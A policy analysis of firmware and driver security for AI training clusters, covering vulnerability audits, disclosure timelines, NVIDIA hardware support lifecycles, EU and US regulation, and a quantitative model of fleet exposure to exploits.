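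EU law lets a lawful user decompile a program to make other software work with it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works. It is less clear whether a buyer may decompile a program to search for unknown security flaws, especially if the buyer can't install a correction. Tenants have a further problem because the provider holds the firmware's licence and owns the server.

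Carlini and colleagues worked offline and followed each vendor's bug bounty programme, which sets rules for researchers and pays for reports. An AI developer that buys thousands of servers can avoid much of the uncertainty about whether an audit is allowed by writing permission into the purchase contract. The contract can also require the vendor to provide decrypted images, debugging information and a contact for reports.

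AI companies also restrict this work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work. Security teams can apply for three levels of access with fewer restrictions. In a test of 50 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, reported by The Hacker News, the ordinary safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt, and the safeguards at the basic defensive level blocked 46. At the next level, which is for authorized attacks on a company's own systems, no tasks were blocked and the model completed 34. An auditor who only wants to defend their own servers may therefore still need the second level to confirm flaws.

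### After the report

A vendor that receives an audit has to reproduce each flaw, remove duplicates, write a fix and test it. In May, Anthropic reported that some open-source maintainers had asked it to slow down. It also said severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include the 75 flaws patched by then, out of 530 reported, so it doesn't show how long the others would take.

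Automation can also create new work. Research cited by *The Hacker News* shows that AI-written patches can introduce security problems. The scanning programme that TNW (2026) describes requires a person to approve every patch. Anthropic has put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, part of which will pay for fixing flaws. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that Glasswing hasn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

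An AI developer that audits its suppliers' code would hold a list of ways into its own cluster and other customers' clusters. Until fixes arrive, it should keep this list, and any working exploits, on machines separate from the cluster and let few people read them.

For each finding, Anthropic publishes a digest of the full report in its ledger. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the digest, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can use the digest to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

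Anthropic's disclosure policy also limits how long a flaw stays secret. It follows an industry convention of publishing details 90 days after a flaw is reported, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released within those 90 days. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish details at most 135 days after reporting a flaw.

This timetable is short for firmware. After AMI fixed the MegaRAC login bypass, the median server maker took 43 days to offer its own fix. If an auditor had published 45 days after AMI's fix, that maker's customers would have had two days to install it. A better policy for firmware would start the 45 days when the main server makers have released their fixes, and set a final deadline so that one slow maker can't delay publication forever.

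Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. An audit finding doesn't normally trigger this duty, so customers can't rely on the Act to learn which flaws a vendor has found but not yet fixed.

### Independent firmware reviews

The Open Compute Project's review scheme, SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), avoids several of these problems. A device vendor hires an approved security firm and gives it access to the source code. The firm reports any flaws to the vendor, which can fix them before the firm issues a short report for customers. That report lists the remaining flaws and identifies the exact firmware by its digest, which an operator can compare with the digest of the firmware on its own devices.

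When an outside firm reviews a vendor's source code, customers don't each have to repeat the same audit, and the firm doesn't need to decompile anything. The arrangement also keeps details of any flaws from attackers while the vendor prepares fixes. But the vendor pays for the review, and the two parties can agree on a narrow scope, so customers should check which parts of the code the firm examined.

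A review also applies to only one build. If a server maker modifies the firmware or the vendor releases a new version, the digest changes and the old report no longer applies. A model could help the reviewer examine just the differences, which would make it practical to review every release. A buyer could require these reviews in its contract.

### Shorter exposure or a longer queue

An audit shortens exposure if it leads to a fix for a flaw that attackers would otherwise have found and used, but it can lengthen exposure if it leads to publication of a flaw they would have missed. Which effect is larger depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw on their own and how long the operator takes to patch.

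For example, suppose attackers have a 10% chance of finding a flaw themselves and would then use it unnoticed for 300 days. Without an audit, the expected exposure is 30 days. With an audit, the vendor publishes a fix and attackers have an exploit a day later. An operator that installs the fix after 10 days is exposed for 9 days, so it benefits from the audit. An operator that needs 53 days to install a firmware fix is exposed for 52 days, so it is worse off.

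These numbers are illustrative, and the firmware result could easily change. If attackers build exploits for only half of the published flaws, the expected exposure falls to 26 days, slightly less than without the audit. If AI raises the attackers' chance of finding the flaw themselves to 30%, the expected exposure without an audit rises to 90 days. The case for auditing therefore strengthens as attackers' models improve, even for firmware that takes weeks to patch.

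A large number of findings lengthens the vendor's queue more than the operator's, because one release can fix many flaws. Suppose a vendor can fix 20 flaws a month and receives 200 reports at once. After 90 days it will have fixed about 60, so 140 could become public without a fix. If a quarter of the 200 are severe, as in Anthropic's October totals, the vendor can fix those 50 first, in about 75 days, but only if somebody identifies them early.

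An AI developer can help by confirming and ranking its findings before reporting them, because sending every suspicion to the vendor would probably delay the fixes the developer needs most. The developer can also include a compensating control with each finding. It can apply the control to its own servers immediately, and the vendor can publish it later for other customers.

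## Vendor support that ends before the hardware is retired

A vendor will fix a reported flaw only while it still supports the product. Support ends in stages. At end of sale, the vendor stops taking orders. At the end of feature updates, it stops adding features but still fixes security flaws. At end of support, it stops fixing security flaws too.

The last two stages can be years apart. NVIDIA released the last full driver for its Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GeForce consumer cards in October 2025, but Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA plans quarterly security updates for them through October 2028. One of these updates, version 582.28, fixed several flaws, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases important GeForce Security Update Driver*.

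### Several end dates in one server

Each supplier of a server's parts sets its own schedule.

| Part | What determines the end date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver branch | NVIDIA's schedule for that branch | Branch 535 ended in June 2026 |
| GPU generation | The last driver branch that works with it | Volta ends with branch 580 |
| BMC and UEFI | The server maker's decision for each model | NVIDIA ended support for its own Volta servers in August 2025 |
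| Network card | The card vendor's firmware branches and the server maker's versions | A BlueField fix in 2025 came out for four branches |
| Switch | The branch of its operating system | The record of a September 2026 flaw in Dell's OS10 lists a fix only on a newer branch |
| Operating system | The Linux distributor's schedule | Ubuntu 24.04, the basis of NVIDIA's DGX OS 7, has standard support until 2029 |

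NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* describes three kinds of data-centre driver branch. New feature branches are for early adopters and have no stated support period. Production branches get fixes for up to a year. Long-term support branches get them for three years, but only on a "reasonable effort basis", so NVIDIA doesn't promise to fix every flaw. NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists support for production branch 595 as ending in March 2027 and for long-term branch 580 in June 2028.

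Driver branch 535 had its last release on April 28, 2026, according to endoflife.date, a community list of support dates. Operators still using the branch in September therefore got no fixes for it when that month's large driver bulletin came out. They could switch to branch 580 without replacing any GPUs, but they had to test a new branch instead of a small update.

Switching to a new driver branch can fail. Support for branch 550 ended in June 2025, and upgrading DGX OS then replaced it with branch 570. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* reports that the new driver's kernel modules failed to install on some systems, which then crashed on restart.

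### End dates from the V100 to Blackwell

The table covers four generations of NVIDIA hardware: the V100 (Volta, 2017), the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022), and the newer Blackwell systems.

| Hardware | End of sale | Support for NVIDIA's own servers | Driver security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 32 GB PCIe card: last orders September 15, 2021; last shipments January 14, 2022 | DGX-1, DGX-2 and DGX Station: ended August 2025 | End with branch 580 in June 2028 |
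| A100 | 80 GB PCIe card and four-GPU board: last orders April 26, 2024; last shipments December 31, 2024 | DGX A100: current | Continue in newer branches; no final date listed |
| H100 | One Cisco server: last orders July 19, 2025 | DGX H100: current | Continue in newer branches; no final date listed |
| Blackwell | No date listed | DGX B200, B300, GB200 and GB300: current | Continue in newer branches; no final date listed |

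The V100 sale dates come from Boston's *End of Life Notice* (2021), and the A100 dates come from One Stop Systems' *NVIDIA HGX A100 4-GPU 80GB, NVIDIA PCIe A100 80GB CoWoS HBM2*. Both companies sell NVIDIA hardware, and other sellers may have had different deadlines. The H100 date comes from Cisco and applies to a single server model, so it doesn't mean NVIDIA stopped selling the GPU.

A V100 server can have a current driver after support for the rest of the machine has ended. TechSpot reports that 580 is the last driver branch for Volta, so a DGX-2 can receive driver fixes until June 2028. But NVIDIA stopped supporting the server in August 2025, according to its *DGX OS 7 / Ubuntu 24.04*. An operator who checks only the driver version could believe the whole machine is up to date when its BMC and UEFI no longer get fixes.

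Operators may also find conflicting dates. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for DGX OS 6 still list the V100 servers as supported. Park Place Technologies' *NVIDIA End Of Life List* gives June 2023 for the DGX-1 and DGX-2, more than two years before NVIDIA's own date.

Vendors sometimes change support dates after announcing them. NVIDIA released version 8.0 of AI Enterprise, its paid software package, in November 2025 with support for the V100. According to NVIDIA's *End of Life Notices*, the company removed that support from version 8.1 in May 2026 and then retroactively from 8.0. Version 7 still supports the V100 until its own term ends, so customers who had upgraded during those six months could return to version 7 or replace the GPUs.

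New hardware can be behind on software too. DGX OS 7.6.0, released on September 14, 2026, lets customers upgrade to DGX OS 8, but NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) list that upgrade as unsupported on the GB200 and GB300.

### How long companies keep their servers

Companies rarely announce when they will retire a server, but in their accounts they estimate its useful life, the period over which they spread its cost. In their 2025 filings, Alphabet, Microsoft and CoreWeave used six years, Meta used five and a half, and Amazon used five for some servers and six for others.

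Investors dispute these estimates because a longer assumed life makes annual profits look higher. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. The investor Michael Burry thinks the largest technology companies assume lives that are too long and so will understate this cost by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) isn't convinced that the estimates are unreasonable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

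Companies will retire many GPUs before support ends if Burry is right, but more machines will outlast their support if Nadella is right. Companies that are short of cash also have a reason to keep old servers. Amazon's heavy spending on AI and cloud infrastructure pushed its free cash flow over the previous twelve months below zero by mid-2026, according to *AI's payback math* (Chang, 2026).

Vendors' usual minimum support periods are shorter than these service lives. According to an answer in *A100 80G End of Life*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, NVIDIA typically supports a GPU's software for at least three years after the last orders, and usually for much longer. Three years from One Stop Systems' last-order deadline for the A100 would end in April 2027, but a card from the last shipment, kept for six years, would stay in service until December 2030.

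The V100's history suggests that the real date will be later. If branch 580 runs to June 2028, the V100 will have received driver fixes for about six years and nine months after Boston's last order date. The same interval for the A100 would end in January 2031, just after that card's sixth year. This is only one precedent, and it covers the driver, not the server's other firmware.

Some owners keep machines even longer. In another forum thread, *Where I can find the product support lifecycle of V100 & A100?*, a user describes rebuilding five DGX-1 servers with V100 GPUs. Another user reports HPE's answer that GPUs get at least five years of hardware support, after which support may be limited. Park Place sells maintenance for hardware that NVIDIA no longer supports. This suggests that a fair number of these machines are still running, but it doesn't show how many handle model weights.

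### What happens after the last fix

Old firmware shares much of its code with new firmware, so researchers keep finding flaws in it after support ends. For example, the network-boot flaw in EDK II was in every release since 2008. A maker may fix such a flaw in its current models but not in its old ones. Attackers can then find the flaw by patch diffing the new firmware and exploit it on the old boards. The exposure window on those boards stays open until the owner retires them or, where possible, installs other firmware.

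Advisories may also stop listing old hardware models. If a maker checks only supported products, its list of affected models can leave out a vulnerable one. A scanner that relies on the list will then not flag that model, even though nobody has tested it.

Owners of servers with old BMCs don't always know which flaws will stay unpatched. NetApp's HCI customers knew that no MegaRAC fix was coming, so they could isolate or replace the machines. Servers with HPE's iLO 4 can appear fully patched even though they still have IPMI's password leak. Owners of servers with Intel's discontinued OpenBMC might never have received a warning, because the flaw in its web server had no CVE number.

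Many hardware models could have this problem, including the quarter of those in Binarly's collection that had gone more than two years without a release. Some of their makers may never have announced an end date for support.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Article 13 of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024), also requires each security update to remain available for at least ten years. At the time of purchase, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends.

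The minimum support period is five years, and makers should support products for longer if customers normally keep them longer. The European Union lists motherboards, microprocessors and switches as examples in the Act's explanatory recitals. A maker that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These support duties begin on December 11, 2027, and generally don't cover products that reached the EU market earlier. A company that buys a Blackwell server today therefore can't use the Act to demand five years of fixes. But the guidance that Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarizes doesn't exempt products just because they were developed before that date, so a server of the same model sold in 2028 could be covered.

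Reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, when the EU's reporting platform opened (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026). According to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), they cover older products and continue after support ends. The maker of a ten-year-old BMC may therefore have to report an attack without having to fix the flaw. Once a maker is reasonably certain that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. A published exploit doesn't trigger the duty until somebody uses it.

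Server makers have some room to shorten the support period because they may consider how long their suppliers support important components. A server maker could cite a BMC supplier's schedule, for example, to justify five years of support instead of eight. The rules for retiring old software are stricter. A maker can stop fixing an earlier version if customers can move to the latest one at no extra cost, but under the guidance, having to buy new hardware is an extra cost. A GPU maker therefore probably couldn't use this rule to stop fixing a driver branch if the next branch didn't support its customers' GPUs.

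The recitals also include a non-binding suggestion that makers consider releasing their source code when support ends, either publicly or to a company that will keep providing fixes. The code would be of little use on a server that accepts only firmware signed with the maker's key, unless the maker also released a way for owners to install their own key.

### US directives on unsupported devices

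CISA's directive BOD 26-02, issued on February 5, 2026, orders US civilian agencies to remove unsupported "edge devices". Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* lists routers, firewalls and switches among them, but not servers or BMCs. CISA also said unsupported devices shouldn't be anywhere on federal networks.

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the directive gave agencies three months to report devices on CISA's list, until February 2027 to remove listed devices whose support has ended, and until August 2027 to remove all other unsupported edge devices. By February 2028, agencies need a permanent process for replacing devices before support ends. The directive exempts cloud services bought through FedRAMP, the government's approval programme, and doesn't bind private AI developers.

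BOD 26-04 also requires agencies to check for signs of intrusion when a flaw has a three-day deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Agencies can leave some low-risk flaws until a system's next major upgrade. If an unsupported device has one of the urgent flaws and no patch exists, the agency must disconnect the device or block access to the flaw. In a 2025 emergency directive on Cisco firewalls, CISA told agencies to disconnect unsupported firewalls and upgrade those they kept.

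### Choosing between extension, reuse and retirement

| Option | What it provides | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer vendor support | Fixes for the parts named in the contract | Flaws in other suppliers' parts | Depends on the contract |
| Third-party maintenance | Repairs and spare parts | Flaws in signed firmware | 30–40% less than NVIDIA's contract, according to Park Place |
| Open firmware | Fixes for the BMC and sometimes UEFI | Flaws in GPU and network card firmware | Engineers' time for each type of board |
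| Work without weights | Less for an attacker to steal | All the flaws | A separate network, and less flexible use of the machines |
| Retirement | Removal of the vulnerable machine | None on that machine | Replacement hardware |

Extended support is the simplest option where the vendor offers it, but it may end before the owner retires the machine. NVIDIA offered system support and access to its AI software for DGX servers (NVIDIA, 2020), but stopped supporting the DGX-1 and DGX-2 in August 2025. Before signing, a buyer should ask when support ends for every part and negotiate support that lasts until the planned retirement. Third-party maintenance is cheaper, but the maintenance company can only do repairs such as replacing a failed fan, and can't sign new BMC firmware.

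Open firmware makes sense mainly for large fleets. Suppose a company planned to use a server with eight $40,000 GPUs for six years, but BMC support ends after five. A sixth of the GPUs' original cost, about $53,000 per server, has not yet been depreciated. If porting OpenBMC to the board and maintaining it for a year costs $5 million, the company needs about 94 servers for their remaining value to cover that cost. This comparison ignores resale value and the better performance of new GPUs, both of which favour retirement. The port also works only if the board accepts firmware built by the owner.

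Old GPUs can still do useful work that doesn't involve valuable weights, such as testing software or preparing public data. But even a machine with no weights on it can put them at risk if it keeps passwords for the model storage or can reach the main cluster. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices*, a 2026 fact sheet from CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that state-backed attackers use unsupported devices to reach modern, supported systems. The old machines therefore need their own scheduler, credentials and networks, including a separate management network.

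The safest deadline for moving valuable weights off a server is the date when support first ends for any part an attacker could reach. By that rule, operators should have moved such weights off a DGX-2 by August 2025, even though its GPU driver may receive fixes until June 2028.

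## How long a fleet stays exposed

A simple model combines the delays at each layer. Suppose a server's patch latency is P days and the time to a working exploit is E days, both counted from the flaw's disclosure. The exposure window is the difference between them, or zero if the patch comes first:

exposure = max(0, P − E)

Adding this up over the fleet gives the total in server-days, and dividing by the number of servers gives the average.

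Suppose 10,000 servers need a firmware fix. The server maker's build arrives on day 30, and the operator installs it at an even pace until day 90, so the average patch latency is 60 days. This is slow but not unusual. Across all kinds of software, the median time to fully resolve a flaw rose to 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon figures in Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

If the exploit takes 60 days to develop, half the servers already have the fix when the exploit appears. The other half are exposed for 15 days on average, so the average across the whole fleet is 7.5 days. If the exploit takes 5 days, every server is exposed, and the average is 60 − 5 = 55 days. If it takes 10 hours, or about 0.4 days, the average rises to 59.6 days.

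| Time to a working exploit | Servers exposed | Average exposure per server | Exposure of the last server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | None | 0 | 0 |
| 60 days | Half | 7.5 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | All | 30 days | 60 days |
| 14 days | All | 46 days | 76 days |
| 5 days | All | 55 days | 85 days |
| 10 hours | All | 59.6 days | 89.6 days |

### From weeks to days, and from days to hours

Cutting exploit development time from 60 days to 5 adds 47.5 days to the average exposure, while cutting it from 5 days to 10 hours adds only 4.6. Once the exploit arrives before the server maker's build, every server is exposed and each day the attacker saves adds one day to the average, so an attacker who already needs only 5 days can add less than 5 more.

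Faster exploits therefore cause a small proportional increase in exposure for an operator that takes three months to install a firmware fix, and a much larger one for an operator that patches quickly. If a fix is available at disclosure and the rollout takes 7 days, as it might for container software, an exploit that takes 5 days to develop leaves an average exposure of 0.3 days. An exploit that takes 10 hours leaves 3.1 days, about eleven times as much.

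### Which delay to shorten

With the 10-hour exploit, the operator in the example can try to speed up its own rollout, the server maker's build, or both.

| Change | Build arrives | Rollout takes | Average exposure | Exposure of the last server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 30 | 60 days | 59.6 days | 89.6 days |
| Faster rollout | Day 30 | 7 days | 33.1 days | 36.6 days |
| No vendor delay | Day 0 | 60 days | 29.6 days | 59.6 days |
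| Both | Day 0 | 7 days | 3.1 days | 6.6 days |

Every server stays exposed throughout the vendor's delay, but the average server stays exposed for only half of the rollout. Cutting 30 days from the vendor's delay therefore lowers average exposure by 30 days, while cutting 53 days from the rollout lowers it by only 26.5 days.

The operator can also patch the servers that handle valuable model weights first. If there are 1,000 of them, they all have the fix by day 36 even at the original pace. Their average exposure is 32.6 days, slightly shorter than if the operator had patched the whole fleet in a week. This helps less if an attacker can reach those servers from the 9,000 that are still unpatched.

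A compensating control can work faster than any of these changes. If an exploit is ready 10 hours after disclosure and the operator switches off the vulnerable feature on every server at 24 hours, each server is exposed for 14 hours. This assumes that switching off the feature blocks the attack completely, which few controls do.

### The last unpatched server

An attacker who can reach the whole fleet needs only one vulnerable server, so the fleet stays vulnerable until the operator patches the last one. An average doesn't show this, because it treats 10,000 servers exposed for one day each the same as 100 servers exposed for 100 days each. Judged by when the last server is patched, the 7-day rollout is better than removing the vendor's delay, because it leaves that server exposed for 36.6 days instead of 59.6.

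Suppose ten of the 10,000 servers return to the cluster from a repair queue still unpatched, and the operator doesn't notice until day 180. The average exposure rises by only about 0.12 days, or three hours, but the fleet has at least one vulnerable server for twice as long. From day 90 on, a report would show that 99.9% of the servers had the fix, and the operator might consider the job finished.

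The average is more useful when the attacker can't choose a server, such as when a scheduler assigns jobs to machines at random. If 100 of the 10,000 servers are unpatched, a job on one server has a 1% chance of landing on an unpatched one. A job on 100 servers has about a 63% chance of landing on at least one, so the largest jobs are the most likely to reach an unpatched server.

### Several flaws at once

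An operator rarely has only one open flaw. The average number open at once equals the rate at which new flaws arrive times how long each stays open. If 12 serious flaws arrive a year and each stays open somewhere in the fleet for 90 days, the average is 12 × 90 / 365, or about three.

If the flaws arrive at random times, the chance that none is open on a given day is e^(−2.96), or about 5%. The fleet is then free of known serious flaws for about 19 days a year. The table shows how this changes as flaws arrive more often, and how much an operator gains by patching quickly.

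| Serious flaws per year | Average number open, if each takes 90 days | Days a year with none open | Average number open, if each takes 7 days | Days a year with none open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.0 | 19 | 0.2 | 290 |
| 24 | 5.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 230 |
| 48 | 11.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 145 |

AI is probably already raising the rate. More than 67,000 new CVEs had appeared in 2026 by late September, and experts expected 96,000 by December, according to Greig. The monthly number of exploited flaws was two-thirds higher between January and August 2026 than in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives an increase of almost 100%, perhaps because it compares different periods. These figures cover software in general, so the rate for training-cluster components could be rising faster or more slowly.

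In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, deSouza (2026), argued in April that the time between disclosure and exploitation had largely vanished. He considers the main concern now to be how many exploits organizations must defend against at once. The model supports this for slow operators, because faster exploits can add at most a few days of exposure per flaw, while the number of flaws has no comparable limit.

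AI can also raise the share of flaws that attackers manage to exploit. If attackers build exploits for a quarter of the 12 flaws, an average of 0.7 exploitable flaws are open at any time. If better models raise that share to half, the average doubles, just as it would if there were twice as many flaws.

An operator can fix more flaws without more restarts by updating each server once every 60 days with whatever fixes are ready. Each fix would still reach the average server 30 days after its release and the last server after 60, however many fixes there were. If the operator instead rolled out fixes one at a time, taking 60 days for each, it could complete only six a year and would fall behind. Larger batches require more testing, though, and are more likely to contain a faulty update.

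### Exploits that exist before disclosure

If attackers have an exploit before the flaw becomes public, E is negative and the same formula applies. An exploit that exists a week before disclosure gives E = −7, so the average exposure in the example is 60 + 7 = 67 days. An operator that patched every server at the moment of disclosure would still have been exposed for a week.

Patching speed matters less when the attacker has a longer head start. If an attacker finds the flaw five months before disclosure, the average exposure is 210 days. Removing the vendor delay and rolling out the patch in 7 days would reduce that by about a quarter, to 153.5 days.

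A day of exposure is usually less dangerous before a flaw is disclosed than after, because until then only those who have found the flaw can exploit it. This may be changing. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes attackers developed with AI. The attackers planned to use it in a wide-scale attack, which Google may have prevented by finding the exploit first.

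Putting an average time-to-exploit, such as the minus seven days from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), into the formula as if it applied to every flaw can understate exposure. Suppose attackers exploit half of all flaws on the day of disclosure and the other half after 120 days. The mean time-to-exploit is 60 days, for which the formula gives an average exposure of 7.5 days. But the flaws exploited on the day of disclosure leave servers exposed for 60 days on average, and the others cause no exposure, so the true average is 30 days. The late exploits don't offset the early ones because exposure can't fall below zero.

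### CISA's deadlines

CISA's directive BOD 26-04 requires US civilian agencies to meet new patch deadlines from December 7, 2026. It replaces a rule that gave agencies 14 days to fix almost any recent flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further reduce the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

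The new deadline depends on four questions: whether the machine is reachable from public networks, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives all 16 combinations:

| What the flaw allows | Internal machine, not in KEV | Internal machine, in KEV | Public machine, not in KEV | Public machine, in KEV |
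|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial control, not automatable | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 60 days | 14 days |
| Partial control, automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Total control, not automatable | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, with a check for intruders |
| Total control, automatable | 60 days | 3 days, with a check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days, with a check for intruders |

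Most servers in a training cluster would count as internal. A GPU driver flaw that requires a program already on the server is probably not automatable from start to finish. An agency could therefore leave the flaw unpatched until the next scheduled upgrade or rebuild, even if it gave an attacker total control.

If that driver flaw entered the KEV catalogue, the agency would have 14 days to fix it. Tenable says the deadline is three days for every listed flaw that allows total control, but the full table doesn't support this. ComplianceHub.wiki (2026) describes a similar case from August, when CISA set a deadline of two weeks for a local Linux flaw and three days for a flaw in internet-facing NetScaler devices.

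A BMC login bypass on an internal network is more urgent, because attackers can automate it and gain total control. The agency has 60 days to fix it, or three days once the flaw is in the catalogue. If those days were counted from disclosure, half the servers in the example would miss the 60-day deadline. All of them would miss a three-day or 14-day deadline, because the server maker's build arrives on day 30.

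Even an agency that patched every server on day 60 would be exposed for 59.6 days to an exploit developed in 10 hours. A KEV listing would shorten the deadline, but only after someone had noticed an attack. The MegaRAC login bypass, for example, was added to the KEV catalogue 106 days after AMI's fix.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that three days is enough only if a patch or mitigation already exists. But few flaws have such a short deadline. Tenable reports that when CISA tested the system at one large agency, 1% of the flaws found on its machines fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for an upgrade.

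Checking for intruders also takes time. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance recommends saving the contents of a machine's memory within a day of the KEV listing and before patching. A GPU server loses this evidence when it restarts, so an operator that patches first could erase the only trace of an attack.

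### Deadlines for cloud providers and AI developers

FedRAMP sets some shorter deadlines for the cloud services it approves. Its rules also take effect on December 7, but FedRAMP (2026) gives providers until March 7, 2027, to comply under a corrective plan. FedRAMP tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless evidence shows otherwise. Under CISA's table, this assumption alone would change the deadline for the GPU driver flaw from the next upgrade to 60 days.

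Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), a provider in the strictest class should respond within 12 hours to a flaw that has the most severe potential impact, is likely to be exploitable and is reachable from the internet. If the flaw isn't reachable from the internet, the provider has one day. The longest timeframe, for flaws with little potential impact, is 192 days.

These times start when the provider has evaluated the flaw, so a slow evaluation adds to the exposure. Providers can meet the times without a patch by applying a compensating control that reduces the potential impact. That makes them more realistic than a patch deadline for an AI developer waiting on a server maker. Flaws in the KEV catalogue still need a patch by CISA's deadline, even if a control already blocks the attack.

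FedRAMP also lets providers check a sample of effectively identical machines, unless this makes detection less effective. Sampling can easily miss the last unpatched servers. If 10 of 10,000 servers are vulnerable and the provider checks 100 at random, it has about a 10% chance of finding any of them. Operators should therefore check every server after a patch rollout.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a nonbinding standard for AI developers, describes protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organization RAND on protecting model weights.

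The *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information, which include FedRAMP's requirements for high-impact systems. It changes some of the selections and adds new controls. FedRAMP's strictest timeframes are therefore a reasonable starting point for an AI developer, but SL5 may not adopt them unchanged. The US standards agency NIST is also developing security controls for AI systems.

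### Whether zero-days make patching pointless

SL5 is meant to stop states, and states can use zero-days. If an attacker always has a flaw that nobody else knows about, patching known flaws quickly may seem to matter little. Counts of exploited flaws partly support this objection. Zero-days made up about seven in ten exploited flaws in 2025 and still about six in ten in the first eight months of 2026, when there were 11 zero-days a month.

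The true share could be higher, because Google Threat Intelligence Group's 2025 count of zero-days can't include flaws that attackers are still using in secret. The group notes that every zero-day it counted has since received a patch.

State attackers also use known flaws. Espionage groups linked to China now share exploits faster, and deSouza writes that this has greatly shortened the time between disclosure and mass exploitation. Each use of a zero-day risks revealing it, so an attacker who can get in through an unpatched N-day has good reason to save the zero-day for another target.

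Faster patching helps less the more often the attacker has a suitable zero-day. Suppose the attacker has one 20% of the time, and any known flaw would work just as well. With 12 flaws a year that each stay open for 90 days, the attacker has a way in on 96% of days. If the operator closes each flaw within 7 days, this falls to 36%. For an attacker who has a zero-day 90% of the time, the same improvement only reduces the figure from over 99% to 92%.

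An attacker may also need several flaws, for example to escape a container, take over the scheduler and then reach the stored weights. If the attacker has an independent 50% chance of holding a zero-day for each of the three steps, the chance of having all three is 12.5%. If two of the steps have known flaws that are still unpatched, the attacker needs only one zero-day, and the chance rises to 50%.

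These replies are weakest against the most capable states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists ways to attack AI developers and separates individual zero-days from "direct access to zero-days at scale". An attacker with a large supply can switch to another flaw each time the operator patches one. Against such an attacker, the operator needs fast patching but also defenses that work against unknown flaws, such as separate networks and limits on how much data can leave the cluster.

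### Whether an internal flaw matters without a foothold

Many flaws in a cluster are useless to an attacker without access to it. An operator might therefore leave internal flaws unpatched and concentrate on keeping intruders out. CISA's table partly reflects this reasoning, since it allows more time to patch internal machines.

The operator can't wait for an intrusion before starting to patch. The security company CrowdStrike measured how long criminals took to move from the first system they entered to another. According to TechInformed, the average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. These intrusions were not specifically into AI clusters, but even a much slower intruder would reach a second system before a 7-day rollout finished.

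A foothold is also more dangerous when many flaws are open. Suppose an intruder has access for ten days before the operator notices. If 12 flaws appear a year and each stays open for 90 days, the chance that at least one is open during the intrusion is 96%. If each stays open for 7 days, the chance falls to 43%. deSouza says that AI agents can combine several minor flaws, so the practical difference between a remotely exploitable flaw and a local one is rapidly disappearing.

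The objection is not very reassuring for the GPU driver and the container toolkit, because researchers, AI agents and outside software in container images already have some access to the fleet.

The case for patching later is stronger for parts that few people or programs can reach, such as BMCs on a well-isolated management network. The operator can reasonably set a later patch deadline for flaws in those parts as long as the isolation holds.
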